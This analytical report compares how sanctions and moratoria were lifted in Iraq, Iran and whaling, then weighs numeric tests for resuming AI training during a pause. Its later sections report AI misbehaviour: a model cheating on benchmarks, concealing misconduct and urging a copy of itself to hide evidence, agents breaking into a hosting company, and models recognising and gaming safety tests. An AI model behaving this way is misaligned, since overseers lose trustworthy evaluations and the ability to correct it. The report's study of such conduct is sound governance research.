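By this time the inspections had ended. Iraq stopped cooperating with them in August 1998 and with routine monitoring in October, and the inspectors left just before the December air strikes. In the Council, the United States and Britain insisted that Iraq disarm completely before sanctions ended, while Russia, France and China wanted to lift the sanctions and use monitoring to prevent Iraq from rearming.

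In March 1999 a UN panel reported that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programs has been eliminated", but that important gaps remained, especially on biological weapons. Supporters and opponents of lifting the restrictions could both cite the report, because they disagreed about how much uncertainty to accept.

In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq* (1999), the staff would be international civil servants from as many parts of the world as possible, and Iraq's remaining tasks would be "clearly defined and precise". Eleven members voted in favour, and Russia, France, China and Malaysia abstained.

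The resolution also set a numerical threshold. If inspectors reported that Iraq had cooperated "in all respects" for 120 days, the Council intended to suspend most trade sanctions for 120 days at a time. The threshold specified only how long Iraq had to cooperate, so the inspectors still had to judge whether it had done so. France's representative complained that the criteria for lifting the sanctions were open to different interpretations.

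It was also much easier to restore the sanctions than to suspend them. An unfavourable report would end a suspension on the fifth working day unless the Council decided otherwise, whereas a favourable report would only lead to a Council vote. Any permanent member could veto the suspension in that vote or veto its renewal 120 days later. China's representative wanted a favourable report to suspend the sanctions automatically. He asked why Iraq would cooperate if it saw no prospect of relief.

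Iraq kept the inspectors out until November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. The 150-kilometre missile limit proved useful when Iraq's records showed that its Al Samoud 2 missile had flown as far as 183 kilometres in tests. Iraq argued that the missile was still legal, but experts UNMOVIC had called in from several countries disagreed, and Iraq destroyed about 70 of the missiles in March 2003.

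The limit settled the dispute about the missile but not the larger dispute about Iraq. The United States and its allies invaded later that month. In May 2003, after Saddam Hussein's government fell, the Council ended the trade sanctions without finding that Iraq had disarmed. American investigators later found no stockpiles of the banned weapons.

### Iran: a finding with a date behind it

In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers (China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States) and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The Security Council endorsed the agreement in *Resolution 2231* (2015). The relief came in stages, each with its own test.

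The first stage depended on concrete steps, many with numerical limits. Iran had to reduce its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to 6,104, and its stock of low-enriched uranium to 300 kilograms. According to the Arms Control Association's *JCPOA at a glance*, the IAEA certified on 16 January 2016 that Iran had taken the key steps. This certification triggered relief from UN, European and American sanctions.

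The UN sanctions ended without another Council vote. Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, describes a similar arrangement from 1995, in which sanctions arising from the war in Bosnia would end a fixed time after the UN Secretary-General reported that Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia had signed a peace agreement. So release conditions can work when outsiders can observe whether they have been met and the governments have agreed beforehand that meeting them is enough.

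*Annex V*, the agreement's implementation plan, set the next stage, Transition Day, for eight years after the agreement took effect in October 2015, or when the IAEA reached its "Broader Conclusion" that all nuclear material in Iran remained in peaceful activities, whichever was earlier. The European Union would then end more of its sanctions. The US government would ask Congress to end some US sanctions, and Iran's government would ask parliament to ratify an agreement giving inspectors wider access.

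The IAEA draws a broader conclusion only if it finds no sign that a country has diverted declared nuclear material and no sign of undeclared material or activities. As in Iraq, inspectors have to rule out something hidden, which can take years even in a country that nobody suspects of building a bomb. In Iran, a single unexplained trace of uranium could hold up the conclusion.

Transition Day would come in October 2023 or when the IAEA reached its expert finding, whichever was earlier. Iran's rivals therefore could not use unanswered questions to postpone it beyond that date. The finding could only bring it forward, which gave Iran a reason to help the inspectors. If the parties had chosen "whichever was later", the IAEA's doubts could have delayed relief indefinitely.

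In return, the other governments accepted the risk that Iran would receive the relief without a clean report. They had some protection because other restrictions on Iran would continue after Transition Day, and they could restore the UN sanctions through a mechanism commonly called snapback.

Galbraith explains that snapback reversed the usual effect of the veto. Any state taking part in the agreement could notify the Council that it believed another party was in "significant non-performance". The old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. The United States, Britain or France could veto that vote, so each could restore the sanctions even if every other Council member objected. The power would expire after ten years, in October 2025. If no state had used it by then, the old sanctions would end permanently.

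The agreement had begun to break down long before either date. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019. In 2021 it stopped giving inspectors the wider access and started enriching some uranium to 60 percent, above the agreed maximum of 3.67 percent. The IAEA therefore had no prospect of reaching its broader conclusion.

In 2020 the United States tried to use snapback, the procedure for restoring UN sanctions on Iran. Thirteen of the other 14 Security Council members rejected the attempt, mostly on the grounds that the United States had left the 2015 nuclear deal and could no longer use its provisions. The sanctions did not return. The procedure was automatic once invoked, but governments still had to agree on who could invoke it.

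Transition Day under the Iran nuclear deal arrived on schedule in October 2023, eight years after the deal was adopted. UN restrictions on Iran's missile programme expired, but Britain and the European Union kept sanctions that they had promised to lift. Although everybody could agree that the date had arrived, the Europeans said Iran had forfeited its claim to relief by violating the deal. Iran replied that the Americans had broken it first.

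In June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its inspection obligations, and Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. On 28 August, Britain, France and Germany invoked snapback. Their power to do so was due to expire in October, which gave them a reason not to wait.

On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four votes, five short of the nine it needed. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the decision by six months also received four. The UN sanctions returned on 28 September.

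Iran, Russia and China called the move invalid. On 18 October 2025 they declared that Resolution 2231 had expired, while the European governments maintained that the old sanctions were back in force. The automatic rule had produced a result without a new agreement, but the governments disagreed about what that result was.

### Whaling: a formula that both sides accepted

The International Whaling Commission sets catch limits under a 1946 convention. In the 1970s it used a formula that required scientists to estimate how large a catch each whale population could sustain, and they often couldn't agree. Partly because of this uncertainty, the commission voted in 1982 to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season.

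Changing the International Whaling Commission's catch limits requires three-quarters of the votes cast. The whaling moratorium passed by 25 votes to 7, with five abstentions, so it had one vote to spare. Under its text, the commission would assess the effects on whale populations by 1990 at the latest and "consider" other catch limits. The text did not specify what the assessment would have to show before whaling could resume.

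The commission's scientists spent the following years on a better formula, the Revised Management Procedure. It uses two kinds of data: records of past catches, and surveys of current numbers with their margins of error. A simple model of population growth combines these to estimate how large the population was before whaling and how fast it can grow. The central rule is

catch limit = 3 × g × (D − 0.54) × N

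Here N is the current number of whales, D is that number as a share of the population before whaling, and g measures how productive the population is. If D is 0.54 or less, the catch limit is zero. The 0.54 came from the earlier formula. Scientists had assumed that a population at 60 percent of its original size could sustain the largest catch, and the commission protected any population more than a tenth below that level.

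Suppose a population numbered 100,000 before whaling and g is 0.02. If 80,000 whales are left, the limit is

3 × 0.02 × (0.80 − 0.54) × 80,000 ≈ 1,250 whales a year

With 60,000 whales, it falls to about 216, and with 54,000 or fewer, nobody may catch any.

Nobody knows g or D exactly, so the procedure calculates the limit for many combinations of values that fit the data and takes a result slightly below the middle of the range. After eight years without a new survey, the limit falls by a fifth of its original value each year until it reaches zero, which gives whalers a reason to keep paying for surveys.

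The scientists tested five competing procedures in computer simulations of a century of whaling. In some simulations, surveys overestimated the population or records showed only half of past catches. In 1991 the commission chose the one designed by the biologist Justin Cooke.

The commission also had to choose how cautious to be. The options aimed to leave a typical population at 60, 66 or 72 percent of its original size after a century, and the commission chose 72 percent.

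In 1993 the scientific committee unanimously recommended the finished procedure, but the commission did not adopt it. The committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. The commission accepted the procedure in 1994 but decided not to use it until members had also agreed on an inspection system.

This was a reasonable demand, because it was just coming to light that Soviet whaling fleets had concealed the killing of about 180,000 whales over several decades. But the talks on inspection also covered who would pay, how quickly whalers had to kill the animals and whether countries could continue to catch whales for research. The talks broke down in 2006.

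Many governments would have opposed whaling under any inspection system. Australia had decided in 1979 to oppose all commercial whaling. At the same 1994 meeting that accepted the formula, the commission created a sanctuary around Antarctica. It banned commercial whaling there "irrespective of the conservation status" of the whales, so the ban would apply even to a fully recovered population.

The whaling countries pointed out that the convention's stated purpose was to conserve whales so that the whaling industry could develop in an orderly way. They saw the moratorium as a temporary response to uncertainty, and they thought the formula had dealt with that uncertainty. Their opponents thought people should stop killing whales for profit, so it no longer mattered to them how many could be killed safely.

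Neither side could win three-quarters of the votes. In 2006 members voted 33 to 32 to declare the moratorium no longer necessary, but the declaration did not change the catch limits. In 2018 they voted 41 to 27 against Japan's proposal to reopen commercial whaling. Japan left the commission the following year and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

Norway had resumed commercial whaling in 1993, using a formal objection that exempted it from the moratorium, and Iceland resumed in 2006. Both Norway and Japan have based their catch limits on the procedure, although Norway has often used a less cautious setting. The formula was therefore acceptable to whaling countries, but the others still did not agree to lift the ban.

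Of the three cases, this one is the strongest evidence against relying on an agreed formula. Two governments might likewise accept the same test of whether AI models obey shutdown orders but disagree about what passing it should allow. One might want the pause only to protect against uncontrollable AI. The other might also want to prevent mass unemployment, or to keep its rival from regaining a lead, and would have no reason to end the pause when the models passed.

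A defender of numeric tests could reply that the commission never bound itself to the formula. Members voted for the moratorium in 1982 and finished the formula more than a decade later, when opponents of whaling had good reason to add conditions. If the 1982 text had included a formula and automatically reopened whaling for any population that passed, the whaling countries would have had a much stronger claim. But governments that wanted a permanent ban might then have refused to vote for the moratorium, and it would have failed if two of its supporters had voted against it.

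### What happens if nobody can agree

The tests in the three cases had different defaults, meaning the outcome if the parties reached no decision.

| Restriction | Test for lifting it | Who decided | Default | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embargo on Iraqi exports, 1991 | Iraq completes its disarmament tasks | Security Council, with a veto for each permanent member | Embargo continues | Council ended it in 2003, after the invasion |
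| Sanctions on Iran due to end on Transition Day | Eight years, or the IAEA's broader conclusion if earlier | IAEA for the finding; no decision needed for the date | Sanctions end in October 2023 | UN missile restrictions expired; European sanctions stayed; older UN sanctions returned in 2025 |
| Moratorium on commercial whaling, 1982 | Assessment by 1990; later, a formula and an inspection system | Whaling Commission, by a three-quarters majority | Catch limits stay at zero | Moratorium continued; Norway, Iceland and Japan resumed whaling outside it |

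The default can matter more than the test. Suppose that five governments each have an 80 percent chance of wanting to end a restriction, independently of one another. If all five must agree to end it, the chance that it ends is

0.8^5 ≈ 33 percent

If the restriction instead expires unless all five agree to keep it, the chance that it ends is

1 − 0.2^5 ≈ 99.97 percent

The governments hold the same opinions in both cases. Real governments influence one another, so the gap would usually be smaller, but the Security Council's experience with Iraq was enough to change its habits. *A Decade of Sanctions against Iraq* (Oette 2002) describes how the Council later stopped imposing sanctions without time limits. The arms embargo it imposed on Ethiopia and Eritrea in 2000, for example, had a twelve-month limit and lapsed the next year. The International Peace Institute's *Terminating Security Council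 Sanctions* raises the question of whether twelve-month limits should become the norm for sanctions in civil conflicts.

An expiry date is more dangerous for an AI pause than for an arms embargo. If governments could not agree to renew the pause, companies could resume frontier training even though nobody had found it safe. Finke recommends a five-year agreement that the parties could extend, but points out that developers who expected a pause to expire could spend its last years preparing to expand. Development might then be faster than if the governments had never paused it.

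The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does the opposite and keeps the existing cap if the two governments disagree. This protects against a hasty restart, but it gives each government the reverse veto that the United States had over Iraqi oil.

The default also affects how governments treat evidence. If a pause continues until both governments agree to end it, a government that wants to prolong it only has to find fault with the latest safety results. If the pause expires on a fixed date, the same government has to persuade its rival that the danger still justifies an extension.

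## Which numbers could serve as a resumption test

A numeric test for ending an AI pause would need a number that stands out enough for two governments to settle on it. Both should be able to observe it, and neither should be able to reach or avoid it by cheating. Reaching it should also mean that training has become safer. Scientists came close to meeting these requirements with the whaling formula, but they could count whales, and the safety of AI training is harder to measure.

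The most obvious candidates for a resumption test are a date, a count of AI incidents, a benchmark score and a failure rate in safety tests.

### A date

A date is the easiest of the four to agree on and check. January 1, 2032 is a more obvious choice than March 9, neither government can make it come sooner, and both will know when it has arrived. But the date could arrive before anyone has concluded that training is safe.

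A date could be justified differently if a pause becomes harder to enforce over time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop trying to make their models more capable, but their stock of chips keeps growing, and their total compute doubles every six months. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader must notice and restart its own programme before the follower catches up.

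At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. This is longer than six months because about four-fifths of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less to learn from a stationary leader as it gets closer. A secret programme that began a year into the pause would need only 8.6 months because it would have more chips, and one that began after two years would need 5.7. The visible gap between the countries would not have changed.

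Gan then asks when cheating pays. In his example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race, and a country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. Inspectors who find a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month will miss it for w months with probability e^(−mw). If they find it in time, both countries go back to racing. Each country will therefore keep the agreement only if

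2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

which requires m × w to be at least ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383.

Monitoring at rate m lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m. Since cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing, neither country will accept a rate above 1.5/27 ≈ 0.056. At that rate, inspectors need at least 6.9 months to deter cheating. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9, and after that, the monitoring needed to deter the follower would outweigh the benefit of the agreement.

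If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation remains possible through month 31.8. The model stops applying then, but cooperation does not necessarily fail. The example pause lasts 36 months, so after month 31.8 the leader would restart on schedule before a secret programme could catch up. The table shows how other changes affect the result.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
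|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, the end of the model's range |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so none of these dates is a forecast. He also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. The monitoring cost includes money and staff but not the risk that inspectors learn military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to inspection.

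Gan also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In Gan's numbers, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would fall behind temporarily but still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A government that cared only about finishing first would therefore have less to fear from a secret programme.

The payoffs also reflect milder risks than those in the scenario from which Gan took several of his other inputs. With that scenario's risks, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would prefer to let the follower cheat, so the leader's threat to restart would not be credible.

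Even while the agreement holds, the cheapest monitoring that deters cheating would miss about 68 percent of secret programmes until it was too late. It deters cheating only because governments would not gain from it on average, and a government might want a much better chance of catching a secret programme in time. Gan also treats each review date separately, so he does not consider whether a government that expected the agreement to collapse in month 19 would break it in month 17.

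The mechanism is still plausible as long as chips accumulate during a pause, and it makes it hard to choose a restart date. The two governments might have to restart while training was still dangerous, because they could no longer enforce the pause. In Gan's example, two years would be an obvious round number but about five months too long. By contrast, in *Plan A*, an AI Futures Project scenario that Gan discusses, the United States and China pause in 2035 and restart in 2040.

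### A count of AI incidents

Two governments could agree to resume training after twelve months without a serious AI incident. Zero stands out as a threshold, but they would first have to decide what counts as an incident, and analysts already disagree about which incidents should trigger a warning between Washington and Beijing. The governments would also have to agree on how to count them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An August investigation by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, which could therefore count as one incident or as 700.

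Either government could also change the count without making AI any safer or more dangerous. Suppose a country has 40 serious incidents in one year and its regulators find half of them, so they report 20. The next year it has 50, but the government has cut the regulators' budget and they find only a fifth, so the reported number falls to 10. A government that wanted to prolong the pause could raise the count by searching harder or using a broader definition.

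A count of zero might also be luck, even if it is reported honestly. If serious incidents occur at random at an average of one a year, about 37 percent of years will have none. At an average of three a year, about 5 percent will have none. The governments could wait for several years without a serious incident, but that record would still be about existing models, and the decision would be about more capable ones.

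A falling incident count can be a bad sign. METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that cheated on tests and sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. In one internal incident, it tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported such behaviour, but said it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A fall from 20 incidents to none could therefore mean that developers had solved the problem or that they could no longer detect it.

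### A benchmark score

A benchmark score of 90 percent is a round figure that both governments could remember, and in principle anyone with the tasks and the model can check it. But the same model can get very different scores on the same tasks.

METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol are an example. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating.

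| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts it as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated; beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of these figures robust. More than one of them can be defended, because cheating is failure when measuring how much honest work the model can do, but a successful cheat is some evidence of what the model can achieve by any means.

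The arrangements for the test would also worry a rival government. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR said it did not change its conclusions as a result. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information, and warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

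The software around a model can matter as much as the scoring. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard set-up and 99.9 percent with one that uses features OpenAI designed for it. The standard set-up is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's features preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

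These were the best scores from each set-up. When ARC Prize turned off Astra's extended reasoning, the scores were 35.2 and 96.7 percent.

OpenAI had already objected to the standard set-up in July. It reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when it enabled similar features. OpenAI argued that these settings match how people use its products. ARC Prize replied, in effect, that both set-ups are legitimate. The standard one compares models under equal conditions, while the other measures what a model can do with its developer's own tools. ARC Prize now publishes both results.

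TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the older model's 7.8 percent. The two scores came from different set-ups, which readers can easily miss.

Suppose a treaty lets training resume once a model scores 90 percent on a safety benchmark, and that this benchmark is as sensitive to the set-up as ARC-AGI-3. State A, which built the model and wants to resume, runs the test with its own software, gets 99.9 percent and announces that the condition is met. State B announces that it isn't, because the model scored only 62.7 percent when State B ran the test with the standard software. Neither state is lying, and repeating the tests would probably produce much the same scores.

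The treaty could specify a set-up in advance, but each option has a drawback. If it required the standard software, State A could object that nobody would use the model that way. If it let developers choose, State A could design its software around the test. The treaty could require 90 percent with both, but State B might then find a third set-up in which the model failed. A lower threshold would not reliably help either. Astra would have passed a 60 percent threshold with both kinds of software at its highest reasoning setting, but it scored 59.3 percent with the standard software at the next setting down.

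The tasks may also contain errors. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI released a new version the following month that addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, and a rival government would be unlikely to accept that arrangement in a treaty test.

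Software engineering benchmarks have had similar trouble. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real faults in open-source software. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI examined 138 problems that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions, for example for not using a function name that the instructions never mentioned. Every leading model that OpenAI tested had also seen some of the problems or answers during training.

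OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of the replacement's tasks were broken too. Human reviewers judged 34.1 percent broken, while a process that relied more on AI agents found 27.4 percent. Some of the faulty tests rejected correct solutions and others accepted incomplete ones, so the errors could raise or lower a score. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

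Researchers can correct or abandon a faulty benchmark within months. Two governments that had written one into a treaty would have to renegotiate it, as they would an outdated compute cap. Keeping a benchmark's tasks secret would make it harder to train models on them but would also make errors harder for outsiders to find.

All these benchmarks measure ability, and ability is a poor reason to resume training. A model that scores 99 percent on a software test may be more dangerous than one that scores 40 percent. Such scores could help governments decide when to stop training, although a model might then deliberately underperform. To decide when to resume, governments would need to measure how often a model does something harmful.

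### A failure rate in safety tests

The governments could require a model to complete a long series of safety tests without a failure. Zero failures stands out more than a threshold of 90 percent, and it has a clear statistical meaning under certain conditions.

Suppose that a model fails each test with probability p and that the tests are independent. The chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below some value, we find the p at which a clean record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

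(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p this gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to AI safety tests and traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

The table shows how many tests the rule requires. Its last column gives the chance that a model with the stated failure rate would pass all 520 tests in a set the size of AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests.

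| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed without a failure | Chance of passing 520 tests anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 59% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 99.9% |

Kaur concludes that current test collections can give good evidence about common harms but are far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The largest of the eight collections Kaur examines has 2,100 items.

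Three million tests may be feasible if they are short. If each takes a minute, 1,000 copies of the model could finish in 50 hours. But if each test is a day-long task, the kind in which an autonomous agent might do the most damage, the same 1,000 copies would need more than eight years. A single failure would raise the required number to about 4.7 million.

The governments would also have to agree on the confidence level. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing automated control systems, uses 90 percent confidence, at which about 45 clean runs are enough to rule out a 5 percent failure rate. At 95 percent confidence, it takes 59. For a failure rate of one in a million, it would take 2.3 million clean runs at 90 percent confidence and 4.6 million at 99 percent. The failure rate itself is also a political choice. If people gave a model a million orders a day, a rate of one in a million would mean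 about one failure a day.

A failure rate of zero means little without the number of tests. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it reported results from a new test, inspired by the Hugging Face attack, of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra in 0 percent. That is a large improvement, but zero failures in 50 tests would be compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6 percent, and zero in 5,000 with a rate of 0.06 percent.

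The calculation also assumes that each test provides separate information. Developers often produce tests by rewording a much smaller number of originals, and a model that passes one version will probably pass the others. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of tests by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of versions of each original and ρ measures how similar the results are within a group. With 25 versions and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. Three million tests would then be worth only about 880,000.

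### Attackers and models that recognise tests

The rule of three applies only to situations like those in the tests. If a company draws its tests from ordinary use, three million clean results are good evidence about that use. They are weaker evidence about misuse, because people who want to misuse a model look for requests that make it fail.

Suppose one unusual phrase always defeats a model's safeguards and appears in one of every billion ordinary requests. A test of three million random requests will almost certainly miss it. Once somebody publishes the phrase, attackers can make the model fail whenever they like. The measured failure rate was accurate for the testers' requests, but it is almost no help in predicting what attackers can do.

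The usual response is red teaming, in which skilled people try to make the model misbehave. This can provide much more information per attempt. In an example from Kaur, a full campaign of attacks succeeds against a dangerous model 90 percent of the time and against an acceptable one 10 percent of the time. A dangerous model would survive two independent campaigns 1 percent of the time, and an acceptable one would survive them 81 percent of the time. By Kaur's measure, one such campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary tests for a harm that occurs once in a thousand requests.

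But to know that their attacks work 90 percent of the time, the testers must try them on a model already known to be dangerous. A hundred related attempts by one expert count as one campaign, since each attempt builds on the last. A government that wanted to resume could choose weak attackers and report that every campaign had failed, while a rival could choose attackers so skilled that no useful model would pass.

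A model might also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent tasks and asked them which came from tests and which from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

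Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognise a test, not whether they act on that recognition. They also review earlier evidence. In 2025 Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. The same year, Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. Other researchers altered the internal activity associated with recognising tests and found that some models' safety-related behaviour changed.

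The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Knecht and colleagues that models' behaviour changes little when they say they are in a test. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who treat recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it as separate abilities. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 openly available models, similarly warns that benchmark-based safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

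*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator has already declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

A short calculation shows why more tests may not solve this problem. Suppose that a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, which happens a share r of the time, and otherwise fails at its real rate p. Its failure rate in tests is then p × (1 − r), so n clean results show only that

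p ≤ 3 / [n × (1 − r)]

Three million clean results rule out only rates above ten in a million if the model recognises 90 percent of tests, and only rates above a hundred in a million if it recognises 99 percent. If it recognises every test, no number of clean results can put an upper limit on p. The governments would therefore need to know r, the share of tests the model recognises, and the model might be able to hide that as well.

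Researchers have had some success with a more direct method. In 2025 Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users. This method requires access to the model's internals, which a government would be reluctant to give a rival's inspectors.

Safety tests are still useful, but for rare harms they are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. In one of Kaur's comparisons, testers want to know whether a model causes harm once in 10,000 requests or half as often. One harmful answer in 520 requests is about 26 times as strong as evidence for the higher rate as no harmful answers would be for the lower rate. Two governments could therefore have a stronger reason to prolong a pause after a failed test than to end it after a passed one.

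### Counting an input and measuring safety

A compute cap limits an input to training. Inspectors may have trouble finding every chip, but counting chips doesn't change how they behave. If two governments disagree about the total, they can examine the same records or count again. They may also be able to check one method against another, as American and Soviet scientists did with nuclear yields.

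No second instrument can measure how often a future AI model will fail in public use. Another problem is that developers can test only models trained below the cap during a pause, while the decision to resume concerns models above it. Three million clean results for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP support resuming only if a model trained with ten times as much compute would behave in much the same way. It might not, because a more capable model may be better at recognising tests.

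The governments could resume in stages, raising the cap by a small amount and testing the new models before each further increase. This would reduce the difference between the models they had tested and the next ones. But they would still have to train each new model before they could test it, so some of the danger might arise before they had the test results.

Governments could instead count inputs to safety, such as the money each country spent on alignment research or the number of years it had run a research programme. Both sides could check these figures more easily than a failure rate. But a country can spend ten billion dollars on research that doesn't work. The governments would be counting the wrong thing because it was easy to count, as happened with launchers in SALT I.

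A failure rate is closer to what the governments want to know, but it relies on assumptions that counting failures can't confirm. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that statistical guarantees for AI agents depend on assumptions that audits do not test. However precisely a treaty stated the required failure rate, experts would still have to judge whether the tests resembled real use, whether the attackers were skilled enough and whether the model had recognised that it was being tested.

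## Whether rival states could accept an expert panel

Even a numeric test needs some expert judgment. The two governments could still choose how much depends on that judgment, and whether they or the experts make the final decision.

### The case for insisting on a number

A government that joins a pause stops research it considers vital. If an expert panel will decide when the research can resume, the government can't know in advance what it would take to end the pause. The panel's members will have careers and families in one country or the other, and some of their evidence will be secret. If the panel votes against resuming, a government that wants to resume can't tell whether the members are being cautious or obstructing it.

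With a numeric test, a government knows before it signs what will end the pause, and it can track its own progress towards the target. The number may be a crude guide to safety, but a rival can't change it alone. A government that fears manipulation more than error therefore has reason to prefer a number to an expert panel.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of a proposed agreement between the United States and China, supports this view with a comparison to nuclear deterrence. Radar stations can detect a missile launch, and each nuclear power knows that the other can detect one. The critic argues that deterrence would work much less well if the only warning came from a panel of experts, notorious for disagreeing, who thought that somebody had launched missiles or might have. The critic thinks AI is in this position because there is no sign of danger as clear as a missile launch.

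The comparison with missile radar is a good argument for clear signals but a weaker one for numeric resumption tests, because a resumption test has to establish that no disaster will follow. Radar can detect a missile attack, but it can't establish that there won't be one.

### Weaknesses in that case

The best reply is that a government that feared the technology as well as its rival would want a right to object to test results. Suppose a treaty lets training resume once a model passes three million safety tests. A model passes, but the government's own scientists find that it recognised the tests. Unless the government could object, the treaty would oblige it to let its rival train something more powerful. Once it had that right, passing the three million tests would no longer guarantee that training could resume.

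The argument for requiring a number also seems weaker when applied to a restart. Governments need a point on which their expectations can converge, but that point can be a procedure instead of a number. Two governments with different ideas of safety could still expect each other to accept a panel with six members from each country, because equal membership stands out as an obvious choice, just as an equal split does when two people divide money.

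Numbers don't provide an obvious point of agreement when nobody knows what to measure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of a proposed American framework for AI regulation, points out that experts have no agreed way to evaluate loss of control over AI, or even its ability to help with cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The framework leaves a government centre to develop the methods later with the companies whose models it would evaluate. Rival governments would probably not find it any easier to develop these methods together.

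A numerical threshold helps governments notice that they disagree, since one can announce a pass while the other announces a failure. A panel could reveal disagreement nearly as well by publishing its votes and reasons. Dissenting opinions might even be more useful than two conflicting scores, because they would identify the evidence in dispute.

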